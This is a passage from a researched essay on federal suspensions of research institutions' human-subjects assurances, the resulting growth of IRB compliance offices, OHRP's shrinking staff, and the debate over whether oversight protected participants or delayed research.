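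| After the third participant enrolls | An outside monitor | Everything done so far | Research Compliance Entity |
| Six months after the first enrollment | An outside monitor | Everything done so far | Research Compliance Entity |

If the Research Compliance Entity has concerns after any of the last three visits, the investigator must stop enrolling participants immediately, and the Governance Board reviews the study.

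These checks target what went wrong in the L-DOPA study. A monitor who compares a new participant's medication list with the entry criteria would notice an antidepressant. But the last scheduled visit comes six months after the first enrollment, so a team that begins departing from its protocol in the second year could go unnoticed unless the institute's other audits catch it. Rutherford began enrolling people in January 2019, and the IRB learned of the death about two and a half years later.

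The institute's own board can resume oversight only after the Research Compliance Entity confirms to OHRP that members and staff have had their training, that members know the federal rules well enough to apply them, that the institute is following its updated procedures, and that it has a way to keep those procedures current. In its closing letter of April 17, 2025, also on the HHS website, OHRP mentioned the board "resuming oversight" after additional training, but did not make clear whether the board had already resumed.

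### Strengthened or replaced?

The institute expanded its internal oversight by creating an Office of Research Compliance and Integrity with three full-time staff. It also wrote a policy on taking participants off medication, required investigators to audit their own studies, and created a post for a director of the whole protection program. In the job advertisement, New York State Psychiatric Institute's *Director, Human Research Protections Program*, the director reports to both the institute's director of research and the chief medical officer of the state mental health agency. The director can therefore take a disagreement with the institute's leaders to someone outside it. The current director, Marianna Azar, used to work at OHRP, according to a 2026 profile, ACRP's *Marianna Azar*.

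Much of this growth came before the restriction. The institute told OHRP about the new director's post in June 2022, and the three-person office already existed when OHRP issued its order a year later. The investigation and pressure from NIH probably explain these changes better than the suspension does. The changes also fit the idea that an outside inquiry gives compliance staff bargaining power, since staff had told the visitors in 2021 that they needed more people.

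OHRP evidently wanted more than a bigger office. After the restriction, the institute handed the most important decisions to outsiders. Outside boards approved studies, an outside firm judged whether investigators were following the protocols, and a third body controlled recruitment. The institute's staff grew and gained a higher rank, but some of the authority to stop a study moved to outsiders.

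That is a reasonable arrangement for an institution whose own board had repeatedly overlooked the same omission. Some of it was meant to be temporary, with Advarra's staff training the internal monitors until they could carry out the pre-enrollment visits on their own. Whether the institute ends up with a stronger office depends on what happens when the consultants leave. OHRP closed the investigation on condition that the institute send monthly reports at least through December 2026, and it planned a follow-up visit, "resources permitting".

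### What the case cost OHRP

Lisa Buchanan, who directed OHRP's compliance division, told STAT that the case had taken up "probably 60-70% of our time". OHRP had help from NIMH's auditors, the institute's own audits and an outside auditor that NIH had required the institute to hire.

OHRP has since become much smaller. Its director, Molly Klote, lost her job on July 18, 2025, after six months (Defino, 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*). Klote had been arranging for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for one more OHRP employee. Buchanan also left, as did Julie Kaneshiro, who signed all three letters to the institute.

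By June 2026 OHRP had 10 employees and no division directors, according to *NIH Vigils Newsletter 6/21/26* (2026) by 27 UNIHTED, an advocacy group that includes current and former NIH staff. An unsigned article on PureSource News gives the same number and adds that OHRP has lost more than half its staff since February 2025. The two accounts appear to draw on the same STAT report, so they don't confirm each other. In 2000, advisers had recommended a staff of at least 42. About 12,500 institutions hold active assurances, or roughly 1,250 per employee. HHS spokeswoman Emily Hilliard responded that the office "remains fully engaged and capable".

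Public Citizen warned in June 2025 that the cuts seriously threatened federal oversight of research ethics. OHRP's published work since then gives some support to that view. In April 2026, the latest letters on HHS's list of 2025 determination letters were three dated May 16. OHRP can settle cases without publishing a letter, so the gap does not prove that enforcement stopped. But other institutions had no new published findings to read from the second half of the year.

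### Whether the threat is still credible

OHRP can still restrict an assurance with one letter, but finding out that an institution deserves it and then supervising the corrections take much more work. If the compliance division has shrunk by half, like the office as a whole, a case as demanding as the institute's would take 120% to 140% of its time. The division could handle such a case only by moving more slowly or relying even more on other people's audits.

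OHRP may sometimes be able to rely on other people's audits. If a funder tells it about a death and an inadequate report, and provides evidence of ineligible participants, the office could act with few staff. The threat of suspension is least credible for an institution like Duke in 1998, which OPRR picked at random and where nobody was known to have been harmed, because finding failures in such a case takes inspectors with time to read meeting minutes.

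A long suspension may also frighten university leaders even if they think another is unlikely. In the earlier illustration, a 1% yearly chance of losing 567 days gave a medical center an expected loss of about $4.7 million a year. If the staff cuts led its leaders to lower their estimate of that chance to 0.1%, the expected loss would still be about $470,000, about 14 times the loss from a 1% chance of a four-day suspension. A long suspension has this effect only while leaders believe that OHRP might impose another.

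PureSource News reports that the institute signed an agreement with HHS in December 2024 that included at least one OHRP site visit within a year, and that the visit has not taken place. The article is not fully reliable, since it dates the end of the restriction to October 2024, when OHRP had only set its conditions. But OHRP had said the follow-up visit would depend on resources, and 27 UNIHTED reported that short staffing had delayed the review of at least one institution where a participant had died.

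## Interviews, surveys and budgets: how compliance offices grew

Johns Hopkins and the New York State Psychiatric Institute hired new staff under close federal scrutiny, which most institutions never faced. The fullest account of how offices at those other institutions changed comes from Sarah Babb, a sociologist who joined the Boston College IRB in 2009. She found that she and the other professors on the board depended on the office staff to explain the regulations. In *Regulating Human Research* (2020), Babb argues that a federal crackdown beginning in the late 1990s turned committees of volunteers into "compliance bureaucracies", her term for compliance offices.

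### From a clerk to a professional staff

Babb interviewed more than fifty people, mostly current or former IRB administrators but also former regulators, consultants and professors who had served on boards. In their accounts, a professor usually chaired the board before the late 1990s, typically without pay and with one clerical employee. The chair was supposed to know the regulations and teach them to the members. Boards took their ethical duties seriously but often paid little attention to the exact rules, and Babb calls these years the era of "approximate compliance". Duke's single board, which had no full-time administrator, fits this description.

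Federal officials then began to punish institutions without fully defining compliance. According to Babb, institutions responded by adopting the strictest reading of the rules and hiring skilled people to apply it. Universities and medical centers with a lot of federally funded biomedical research hired fastest. Liberal arts colleges, which had little federal money to lose, changed much less.

The new employees also took over deciding which studies were exempt from review and what investigators had to change before the board saw a proposal. Experienced employees became voting members and could approve low-risk studies through expedited review. The Boston College board never saw Babb's project because staff ruled it exempt.

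Later figures support this part of the account. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP), the field's accrediting body, collects data from the institutions it accredits. For 2021, AAHRPP (2022) reported that the median academic organization had 225 active studies reviewed by a full board and 662 by expedited review, and had made 290 exemption decisions within a year.

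Babb's interviews are better evidence of how the work changed than of why it changed. Most of her informants worked in the profession the crackdown had helped create, and many were recalling events from well over a decade earlier. Babb thinks the suspensions were only one cause, and that volunteer boards had also become inadequate as biomedical research grew larger, more commercial and more complex.

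### Why audits favor full-time staff

According to Babb, universities worried about their review systems hired administrators rather than more professors because of how regulators judge institutions. The National Research Act of 1974, the law behind the IRB regulations, gives participants no right to sue, and lawsuits over IRBs are rare. A university's main legal danger is a federal audit, which Babb defines broadly as any formal inspection.

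Federal auditors have no power to set precedents about which studies are ethical, so they mainly check whether a properly constituted board made each decision, considered the required criteria and followed local policy. The institution has to prove this with records for every decision. Professors with laboratories and classes to run rarely have time to learn the rules in such detail or keep the files. An employee whose job included checking that enough members were present could have prevented the invalid votes that federal officials found at West Los Angeles, Duke and the New York State Psychiatric Institute.

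Full-time staff also made compliance faster. The strictest interpretations of the rules had badly slowed research, so from about the mid-2000s compliance offices standardized their work to reduce delays.

Babb supports this explanation by comparing three kinds of compliance office. Equal-opportunity offices deal with rules that courts interpret, and courts tend to reward visible signs of good faith. Financial compliance offices and IRB offices face inspectors who want detailed records. Both widely adopted compliance software and outside vendors to save time, while equal-opportunity offices did not. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that inspections shaped IRB offices more than lawsuits did.

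Inspections were common by 2001, when Wagner, Chadwick and Cruz surveyed the offices that reviewed research for veterans' hospitals for *The cost of operating institutional review boards (IRBs) in the VA* (2002). More than half had had a federal audit within four years, and most of those audited in the past year reported only minor problems. The survey doesn't show that inspectors had to shut anything down.

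In *Outsourcing Ethics*, a review of Babb's book for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), the historian Zachary Schrag writes that hospitals and research universities prefer a high but predictable expense to the unpredictable risk of a federal penalty. They treat the compliance office partly as insurance. This would help explain why leaders spent more on it than the expected loss from an unlikely suspension seems to justify, though much of its budget pays for reviews that the law requires anyway.

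### What the staffing surveys measured

No survey recorded staffing nationwide just before the crackdown, so nobody can measure the growth directly. In January 2000, Wagner and Barnett's *Human Subjects Compliance Programs* had to rely on expert opinion for its benchmark of 300 to 350 protocols a year per professional employee. By that standard, Duke's board needed six or seven professional employees to handle its roughly 2,200 protocols a year.

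In July 2001, the month of the Hopkins suspension, Wagner, Chadwick and Cruz sent their survey to the administrators of all 109 IRB offices that handled VA research, including offices at affiliated universities. Eighty replied, and 71 gave enough information to use. Small offices had the equivalent of about one full-time employee, often with only clerical help, much as Babb describes the older system. Large offices had more than five. Of the administrators, 72% said they were understaffed, and most of those wanted one or two more people.

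More than half of the administrators in the survey already had a master's degree or doctorate, and 46% had at least six years of experience with IRBs. These figures fit less well with a sudden change from clerks to professionals. The administrators ran their offices, so they don't represent all the staff, and some may have gained their IRB experience as board members. But many of them had been doing this kind of work before OPRR began its crackdown.

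Later surveys covered different groups. The table includes a 2007 survey, cited by Babb, from the professional association Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research (PRIM&R). The figures for 2009 and 2010 come from AAHRPP data in Relias Media's *New AAHRPP metrics show less IRB funding*, and the latest figures come from the University of Southern California's *HRPP Five Year Analysis* (2024).

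| Date | Who was counted | Staff | Yearly cost or budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | 71 offices reviewing VA research | Average of 2.9 full-time equivalents, and 5.4 at large offices | Average of about $78,000 at small offices, $153,000 at medium and $319,000 at large | Wagner and colleagues |
| 2007 | Respondents to a PRIM&R survey | More than half had at least three full-time employees | Not given | Babb |
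| 2009 to 2010 | AAHRPP clients with 101–500 protocols a year | Not given | Fell from $921,903 to $325,404 | Relias Media |
| 2009 to 2010 | AAHRPP clients with 2,001–4,000 protocols a year | Not given | Rose from nearly $1.3 million to $1.6 million | Relias Media |
| 2021 | Accredited academic organizations | Median of 9.5 | Median of $670,000 | AAHRPP |
| January 2024 | One university | 23, up from 17 five years earlier | Not given | USC |

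The staff column rises from about three employees to nearly ten, but the samples differ too much to treat this as steady growth. The 2001 sample includes many small veterans' hospitals, while the 2021 sample consists of universities that had sought accreditation. Staff numbers vary greatly with size alone. In 2021 the median was 2.8 employees at accredited organizations with up to 500 active studies and 23.4 at those with more than 4,000.

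Another survey suggests that hiring did not keep up with the work. The trade newsletter IRB Advisor's *IRBs say there’s too much work, not enough help* (2005) reported that 45 of the 80 written comments in its salary survey that year concerned staffing or resources. People with complaints are more likely to write comments, so this is weak evidence of a general shortage. By then, a degree had become nearly standard for the work. In Relias Media's *2007 Salary Survey Results*, more than 40% of respondents had a graduate degree, and fewer than 14% had no bachelor's degree.

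Some offices also shrank. In *2010 Salary Survey Results*, about 22% of respondents said their offices had lost staff, up from 12% two years earlier.

### Where the $781,224 figure comes from

Babb writes that a 2007 survey put the median annual cost of running an IRB at an academic medical center at $781,224, with staff salaries as the largest part. The cost of running an IRB is different from a compliance budget.

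Babb's source is an article by Jeanne Speckman and colleagues, *Determining the Costs of Institutional Review Boards* (2007), written mainly to test a way of measuring costs. Speckman's team asked academic IRBs what resources they used and applied standard prices to the answers. The team then visited some of the institutions to check the results. The visits and the survey gave different costs for staff and for the board, but the totals were not statistically different.

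The figure is therefore an estimate of everything an IRB used, apparently including board members' time, some of which a university may not have paid for. The year is the article's publication date, and the data may be older. The article's abstract gives no dollar amount, and Babb's notes also cite the article for a remark two researchers made at a conference in 1980, which looks like a slip. The $781,224 is worth checking against the full article before quoting it.

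Even if the figure is exact, a median for a single period can show only that costs were high, not that they rose. The lower median of $670,000 in 2021 does not mean that compliance became cheaper, because AAHRPP collected budgets from accredited academic organizations of all kinds rather than estimates of resources used at medical centers.

### Rank, votes and the power to audit

A compliance office can get more money without gaining power over the researchers it reviews. The evidence on power is less complete than the evidence on staffing, but several changes involved more than budgets.

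**Reporting lines.** Babb found that the new administrators belonged to a chain of command reaching the top of the university. In a Penn State chart (2024), the human research program is part of an office directed by an associate vice president for research, who is also the "institutional official", the person responsible for the assurance. This gives compliance staff a senior ally. But research vice presidents usually have to bring in grants too, so the arrangement has some of the weakness that critics saw in OPRR when it was part of NIH.

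Compliance staff who joined review boards could vote on the riskiest studies as well as approve minor ones. A compliance employee has less of a conflict of interest than the two grants officials who voted at Duke, but may still be reluctant to vote against a senior professor.

In the 2001 survey, 58% of offices had a research compliance or quality assurance plan, but 38% did not check their own performance at all. By 2021 internal auditing was routine at accredited universities. AAHRPP counted 6,231 internal audits of researchers and 110 inspections of researchers by regulatory agencies. For IRB records, it counted 3,456 internal audits and 25 agency inspections, a ratio of more than 130 to 1.

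Almost half of the IRB chairs surveyed in 2001 received neither pay nor time off from other duties. In 2009, 65% of the institutions in Relias Media's *Data driven* compensated their chairs. In 2021, 89% of accredited academic organizations compensated chairs and vice chairs in some way. The samples differ, but the change is probably too large for that alone to explain it.

From October 2000, NIH required the main researchers on its human studies to have training in protecting participants. By July 2001, 64% of the offices that Wagner and colleagues surveyed had held sessions on these requirements for investigators and students within the past year, and 18% had held no educational sessions of any kind. Online courses later became the usual method. Schrag thinks many researchers learn little from them except not to repeat Nazi atrocities, but an institution can show the certificates to an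 auditor.

### Accreditation after 2001

Accreditation gave compliance staff another reason to ask for resources. AAHRPP, founded in 2001, began accrediting institutions the next year, using standards based on Institute of Medicine criteria. The process is voluntary, and applicants must show their policies and practices to visitors from other institutions, much as universities do to keep their academic accreditation.

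In December 2005, the VA gave AAHRPP a five-year contract to accredit the VA's human research programs. The only competing accreditor then left the field. According to AAHRPP's *Our Mission and History*, 60% of research-intensive American universities and 75% of medical schools eventually were accredited or had begun the process. AAHRPP (2026) announced three more accreditations and nine renewals in March 2026.

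Accreditation can keep an office strong after people have forgotten the suspensions, because the institution has to renew its accreditation. It also produces data, such as the staffing figures USC compiled partly to meet one of AAHRPP's reporting requirements. But AAHRPP accreditation is voluntary, and a university that loses it does not automatically lose federal funding. The universities that apply may also be the ones that already take compliance seriously, so better offices at accredited universities don't show that accreditation improved them.

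### Suspended institutions turn to a commercial board

Some suspended universities sent their studies to commercial IRBs. The largest commercial IRB in 2018 charged $1,864 per study and another $1,076 per lead investigator, according to Babb. Buying reviews let a university with hundreds of studies waiting restart research quickly while it trained new IRBs of its own.

The best-known provider was the Western Institutional Review Board, which took over reviews at Virginia Commonwealth University in 2000. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel later wrote that OHRP had "called upon" the company to re-review studies at suspended institutions. He took this as a sign that federal regulators had confidence in it.

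That was wrong. OHRP's director, Bernard Schwetz, told Shamoo and Woeckner that the office had never asked the company to do this for any institution (*Research Ethics Boards*, 2006). OHRP would tell institutions about several independent boards but did not endorse any. Shamoo and Woeckner added that the company had overseen research by several doctors who were later convicted of research fraud.

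In a published correction in *Research Ethics Boards*, Emanuel (2006) admitted the mistake. He still thought OHRP would not have mentioned a board whose work it distrusted, which is a reasonable guess but not evidence that anyone had checked the company's reviews. He also pointed out that Johns Hopkins, the University of Rochester and the University of Colorado had all ended up consulting the company. He said OHRP had suspended the assurances of all three, but the University of Colorado had halted most of its research itself.

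Institutions without a suspension used outside boards too. By 2021, 92% of accredited academic organizations with their own boards also relied on an external one for some studies, usually a small share. The suspensions explain little of that figure, because since January 2020 the Common Rule has required most American studies that span several institutions to use a single board. A university that joins such a study often has to accept another institution's review.

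Outsourcing makes the size of a university's compliance office harder to interpret. A university that pays an outside board to review its research may employ fewer people and still have competent oversight, or it may lose the expertise it needs to question that board.

### Other explanations for the growth

The suspensions happened during a period when several other events could have persuaded universities to hire. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

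| Rival cause | Why it might explain the growth | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector general's report of June 1998 | It warned that boards had too few resources and too little training | Hiring that began in 1998, before leaders had heard of many suspensions |
| Federal training rules | Institutions had to teach researchers and keep records of it | New jobs in training and record-keeping, created around October 2000 |
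| Growth in research funding | Congress roughly doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 | Staff numbers that rose only in step with the number of studies |
| Lawsuits | Injured participants or their families might sue | Hiring that followed court cases, even where there was little federal money |
| Congressional hearings | Leaders might expect new laws or bad publicity | Hiring that followed hearings, even when no sanction was in the news |

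Lawsuits are probably the weakest of these. They are rare, and the detailed records that offices built up are better suited to a federal audit than to a jury trial. Still, a single large case could frighten a hospital's lawyers.

The inspector general's report and the hearings both put pressure on OPRR to act, so some of their influence on universities came through the suspensions that followed. For example, a university president might have ignored the report in June 1998 but remembered it when Duke lost its assurance in May 1999.

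Research funding is a much stronger alternative explanation for the growth of compliance offices. More money pays for more studies, which need more staff even if nobody fears a sanction. *The State of IRB Staff in America*, a survey of medical school IRBs grouped by their 2008 NIH funding, found that staff numbers and the number of protocols reviewed differed by funding level. Babb's comparison between research universities and liberal arts colleges is ambiguous in the same way, because the institutions with the most to lose from a suspension also had the most new work.

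The 2010 budget figures also seem to support the funding explanation. Marjorie Speers, then AAHRPP's president, attributed the fall in budgets to the end of federal stimulus money. But the 65% drop in one size group is too steep to accept as reported, since only about a fifth of respondents to that year's salary survey said their offices had lost staff. Newly accredited institutions had joined the sample, which could account for much of the difference.

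Comparisons with other countries provide another check, because OHRP's suspensions should have mattered less there. Edward Dove, who reviewed Babb's book for the law website Jotwell, found her main argument convincing but noted that Canadian research boards also rely largely on full-time staff. This suggests that American enforcement was not the only cause. The Canadian evidence is limited, because Dove was relying on personal experience and Canadian institutions that take HHS money for human research must also hold an assurance. In Britain, where government offices coordinate ethics committees, Dove found that volunteer members still played the central role. He suspected some movement toward a compliance bureaucracy there, but much less than in the United States.

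Zywicki (2007) looks for the causes of this growth inside universities. *Institutional Review Boards as Academic Bureaucracies* analyzes IRBs as one more academic bureaucracy. IRBs had spread from medical experiments to all kinds of research on people, including social science. Babb agrees that their reach expanded but blames the cautious readings of the rules that institutions adopted during the crackdown. USC's recent hiring shows that an office can keep growing long after the main wave of suspensions, but not which explanation is right.

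Some direct testimony suggests that fear spread between institutions. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research*, by researchers working with eight sites, describes hospitals that required reviews by both their own board and a university's. The researchers believed the duplication came from fear after regulators had penalized other institutions in well-known cases. However, they did not report asking the boards, and requiring a second review does not necessarily mean that a compliance office became stronger.

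### The comparison still missing

A researcher could start by comparing compliance staff numbers at suspended and unsuspended institutions of similar size, before and after 1999. In an invented example, institutions in both groups begin with 3 employees, and a few years later the suspended ones have 12 and the others have 8. The difference of 4 would be an estimate of how many employees a suspension added at the institution that received it.

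Subtracting the 5 employees that the unsuspended institutions added would give a poor estimate of how suspensions affected those institutions. Frightened leaders might have hired some of the 5 after reading about Duke or Hopkins, and the subtraction would remove that general deterrent effect.

Workload data could help explain the growth in staff. If the number of studies at the unsuspended institutions had risen from 900 to 1,500, hiring in proportion would have raised their staff from 3 to 5. The other 3 employees would need a different explanation, such as training rules or fear of a suspension. Monthly hiring records might show whether the institutions added jobs soon after a suspension or close to the training deadline.

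Choosing the comparison group would be difficult. OPRR and OHRP usually investigated institutions where somebody had complained, and suspended research at those with serious faults. Compliance offices at the suspended institutions had more room to improve than most, and might have grown faster even without an order. OPRR chose Duke at random, which avoids part of this problem, but one university is too few to generalize from. With only about a dozen sanctioned institutions to study, a few unusual cases could change the result.

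Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) sorted 198 papers on research ethics review by theme. The themes included cost, training, membership and compliance with policy, but not the effects of government sanctions. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2011), noted that no national system gathered evidence on how IRB review affects research.

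Staffing records from around 1999 may survive in university budgets, directories and old assurance files, but someone would have to collect them one institution at a time. The effect of the 2023 New York order might be easier to test. RAND, a research organization, worked with OHRP to obtain a complete list of IRBs and surveyed their staff about staffing and resources. The survey ended in May 2018, and RAND intended it as a possible baseline for changes to the Common Rule. Repeating it at the same offices could show whether psychiatric research centers added compliance staff faster than other institutions after 2023, although the pandemic and recent cuts to research funding would complicate the result.

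## Whether participants became safer, and at what cost

There is very little evidence that people in studies became safer after the suspensions. Compliance offices grew after 1998, but a bigger office does not by itself make a drug trial safer. Johns Hopkins doubled its number of review boards within eleven weeks of its suspension, yet nobody published counts of injured participants from before and after it.

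### Fewer citations, fewer investigations

*OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters* (Weil, Rooney, McNeilly and colleagues, 2010) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. It compares OHRP's determination letters from 2002 to 2007 with those from the years of the main suspensions. Three of its six authors worked in OHRP's compliance division.

| | October 1998 to June 2002 | August 2002 to August 2007 |
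|---|---|---|
| Determination letters | 269 | 235 |
| Citations for violations or other deficiencies | 1,120 | 762 |
| New investigations prompted by an allegation | 258 | 131 |
| Institutions cited over the first review of studies | 55% | 56% |
| Institutions cited over consent | 51% | 51% |
| Institutions cited over the review of ongoing studies | 45% | 22% |
| Institutions cited over written procedures | 55% | 20% |

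Citations fell by half, from about 25 a month to 13, but this may not show improvement, because OHRP also opened about half as many investigations, over a longer period. Citations per new investigation rose from 4.3 to 5.8, though that ratio is rough because some letters concerned older cases or routine visits.

OHRP's reach had also shrunk. It had begun passing many privately funded drug studies to the FDA. Among institutions that had held the older Multiple Project Assurance, the share applying the federal rules to all their research fell from over 90% to about 74%. Weil and colleagues thought more institutions might now have robust programs, but added that "there are no empirical data to indicate whether this is the case".

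The share of institutions cited over ongoing reviews and written procedures fell by half or more, while the share cited over consent and the first review of studies did not change. An office can fix the first kind of fault with a calendar and a manual, but fixing the second takes judgment about risk. This pattern roughly fits Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about legalism. Even the procedural gains were uneven, since total citations over written procedures rose from 88 to 113.

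None of this describes American research in general, because OHRP mostly investigated institutions it had received complaints about. In its letters, OHRP also mainly assessed review committees (IRBs). *Common compliance problems* (2004), a trade newsletter's summary of the first analysis, reports that 1,014 of the 1,120 earlier citations concerned IRBs.

### Why more reports can mean safer research

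Institutions also report problems to OHRP. In *Incident Reports and Corrective Actions Received by OHRP*, Ramnath, Cheaves, Buchanan and colleagues counted 6,511 reports between 2008 and 2014. The yearly number rose from 827 in 2008 to 1,105 in 2009, then returned to 827 by 2013. The researchers, several of them OHRP staff, could not tell whether more problems had occurred in 2009 or institutions had reported a larger share of them. OHRP held ten training workshops in 2008, compared with an average of six in other years, and these may have prompted some of the extra reports.

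A stronger compliance office should find and report more problems. In an invented example, a university has 100 mishaps a year and its office hears of 20. After a suspension elsewhere, the university hires more compliance staff, who prevent a quarter of the mishaps and detect 60% of the rest. Mishaps fall to 75, but reports rise to 45. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that research there had become twice as dangerous. OHRP recognizes this and sometimes inspects an institution because it reports few problems.

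The reports also listed 12,326 corrective actions, such as retraining an investigator or rewriting a procedure. Ramnath and colleagues had no follow-up data on whether these worked. OHRP occasionally makes follow-up visits. A letter on the HHS website describes one to Howard University in 2013, to check on corrections OHRP had sought after a 2009 review, when the board had approved numerous studies even though its own questions hadn't been answered. Such visits can show whether a problem persists, but not whether anyone was hurt.

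### The Government Accountability Office's review

In January 2023, GAO reported that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed how well IRBs protect participants, although advisers had been urging the government since 1998 to find a way to do so. GAO accepted that this was hard, because no validated measure of protection existed and an IRB's contribution is difficult to separate from that of the sponsor, the investigator and the research staff.

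Inspections are the main substitute, but what inspectors find depends on how thoroughly they look. Over fiscal years 2010 to 2021, OHRP completed only 29 routine inspections and found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of them, or about 15. The FDA recorded violations serious enough for official action in only 4% of its inspections. The FDA's threshold was higher, but its inspectors also read fewer protocols. They read up to three per visit, while OHRP sent eight to ten people who read 30 to 50.

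OHRP officials also told GAO that none of the violations they found in those 12 years had led to a restriction or condition on an institution. Compliance staff in the 2010s were therefore not reacting to new suspensions.

OHRP cannot calculate a rate of harm because it does not systematically collect the number of participants each board oversees, and its counts of protocols are unreliable. One organization with eight boards reported its combined total for every board, which inflated the count eightfold. During the last revision of the Common Rule, officials considered making investigators report adverse events to a central federal database, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters objected that data from such different studies would not support general conclusions.

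GAO recommended that HHS bring experts together to find better measures. HHS consulted its advisory committee on human research, SACHRP (2023), which favored more inspections, accreditation and training but acknowledged that these were "proxies for quality and effectiveness". The committee asked for grants to study better methods. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented because HHS had held the discussions, although HHS adopted no new measure. GAO also recommended that OHRP correct its protocol counts and assess each year whether it inspects enough boards. Those recommendations were still open in December 2025, and OHRP said staff cuts had slowed the work.

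A more direct test is to send a board a bad study and see whether the board approves it. In 2009, GAO investigators made up a medical device and contacted three independent IRBs about a study of it, which one of them approved. Three boards are far too few to judge a system by, but the method tests a board's judgment, which can't be seen in meeting minutes. Repeating the test at many boards before and after a suspension could show whether their reviews improved.

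### Why death counts do not settle it

Deaths are easier to define than good ethical review. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, a meta-analysis of early cancer trials in children, found fatal adverse events in about 2% of patients, with no steady trend over time. Only 70 of the 170 trials it covered reported on fatal events.

Ochi, Hotta and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment-Related Death in Patients with Small-Cell Lung Cancer in Phase III Trials*, examined 97 trials from 1990 to 2010 with nearly 25,000 patients. Treatment killed 2.95% of the patients. The estimated decline in this death rate was 0.138 percentage points a year. If the trials were spread evenly over the period, the rate would have fallen from about 4.3% to 1.6%, but even a decline that large was not statistically significant. If the decline was real, better supportive care could explain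 it as easily as better oversight. Neither analysis compared suspended institutions with others.

A fall in deaths would be even harder to detect among healthy volunteers like Ellen Roche. Suppose that one volunteer in 100,000 dies, and that better oversight halves the rate (both figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 4.6 million volunteers in each period, with about 46 deaths before the change and 23 after. The absence of a measured fall in deaths is therefore weak evidence against the suspensions, and it is not evidence for them.

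### The case that oversight went too far

Critics argue that the suspensions taught IRBs to protect the institution even when this hindered research. The Illinois White Paper of 2005 is the best-known early statement of this view. It was written by C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois, whose Chicago campus OPRR had sanctioned in 1999. The paper blamed "mission creep" in IRBs on several causes, including exaggerated precautions against shutdowns and a preference for paperwork over hard ethical questions.

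The incentives make this plausible. A board risks a federal investigation if it approves a bad study but faces no penalty for delaying a good one. Researchers have no way to appeal, as City Journal points out in a sympathetic review of Simon Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill*.

Whitney, a physician and ethicist who served on a Stanford review board in the 1990s, describes, among other examples, a researcher who had to warn volunteers about HIV and smallpox before touching their arms with a swab that had touched another healthy person. Warnings like this may do harm as well as waste time. In comments that Astral Codex Ten published, Whitney cites a study by Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna in which people who read a short consent form understood the experiment better than those who read a longer one. They were also more likely to realize that the drug might be dangerous.

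Two of Whitney's cases involve OHRP itself. In one, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, the office tried to stop a study of ways to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. OHRP objected that the doctors and nurses had not signed consent forms as well as the patients. If that account is complete, the objection does not seem to have protected anyone.

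The other case, a trial called SUPPORT, is more evenly balanced. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 sites randomly assigned premature infants to a higher or lower range of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. Fewer infants in the lower range had an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more died. Pediatricians changed their guidelines as a result. In 2013 OHRP found that the consent form at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, left out foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death in one group. City Journal calls the controversy needless and blames it for an enormous delay to medical science.

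Parents could reasonably want to know that chance would decide their baby's oxygen range and that the range might affect survival. OHRP's critics can reply that doctors were already choosing within the same range without knowing which end was safer. OHRP put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance, issued a draft in 2014 and still had not finalized the guidance in January 2023. The trial had ended before OHRP opened the case, so any delay affected later research. OPRR had sanctioned Birmingham in 2000. If OHRP was right about the consent form, that sanction did not prevent a serious lapse in consent a few years later.

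Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) still make this complaint in *Science Is the Thing*, calling for a better balance of power between boards and investigators.

### How many lives does delay cost?

The critics' most serious charge is that delaying research causes deaths. Undark (2024) recounts Whitney's main example, a large study of heart attack treatment published in 1988. He says complicated consent requirements slowed the study, and he estimates that the delay caused 6,000 deaths. But the study was finished a decade before the suspensions began, so even if his estimate is right, the deaths were due to consent rules and not to fear of a federal shutdown after the suspensions at Duke or Hopkins.

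An Australian estimate by Christie and colleagues shows how researchers arrive at such figures:

1. About 36,000 Australians die of cancer each year.
2. Survival improves by about 1% a year, which is worth about 360 lives.
3. Ethics review of one cancer trial took about two months, a sixth of a year.
4. A sixth of 360 is 60 lives.

The calculation works only if review delays *all* the research behind that yearly improvement by two months. A single trial contributes a small part of the improvement, and many trials find that the new treatment is no better than the old one. If 100 trials contributed equally, delaying one of them would lead to 0.6 more deaths. The method also leaves out anyone whom review saved from a dangerous study. Still, small delays to research on common diseases can add up to many deaths, and the defenders of review have no better estimate.

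### What the defenders can show

The defenders' strongest evidence comes from the files, where investigators found bulk approvals at Hopkins and no confirmation that most L-DOPA participants in New York were eligible. These were failures of oversight itself, and the institutions had not corrected them on their own.

Some of what critics call paperwork also protects participants. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reports that the team that treated Jesse Gelsinger had not properly documented the eligibility of any of its 18 patients, and developed eligibility forms only after his death. A completed form should have revealed the ammonia level that made him ineligible. However, the FDA discovered this in an action against one institute, so the case is better evidence for careful records than for suspending a whole university.

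Defenders can also deny that injuries are the right test. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who studies research ethics, told Undark that review is "not a promise that you’re going to be protected against bad things happening", but a promise that a group of reasonable people found the study acceptable to offer. On this view, participants in an unreviewed study have lost something even if they are unharmed, and a suspension that restores review has succeeded.

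There is also evidence that oversight is too weak in places. In *Prenatal Dexamethasone for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia*, Dreger, Feder and Tamar-Mattis (2012) examined the use of a powerful steroid in pregnant women whose daughters might inherit a hormone disorder. Doctors had to start it before they could tell which fetuses were affected girls, so about seven in eight of the fetuses exposed could not benefit. One specialist had treated more than 600 women by 2003. A 2010 review found no data on the children's long-term physical health. Thirty-two academics complained to OHRP and the FDA that year, but both agencies found nothing to pursue, partly because OHRP held that the treatment itself did not need IRB oversight.

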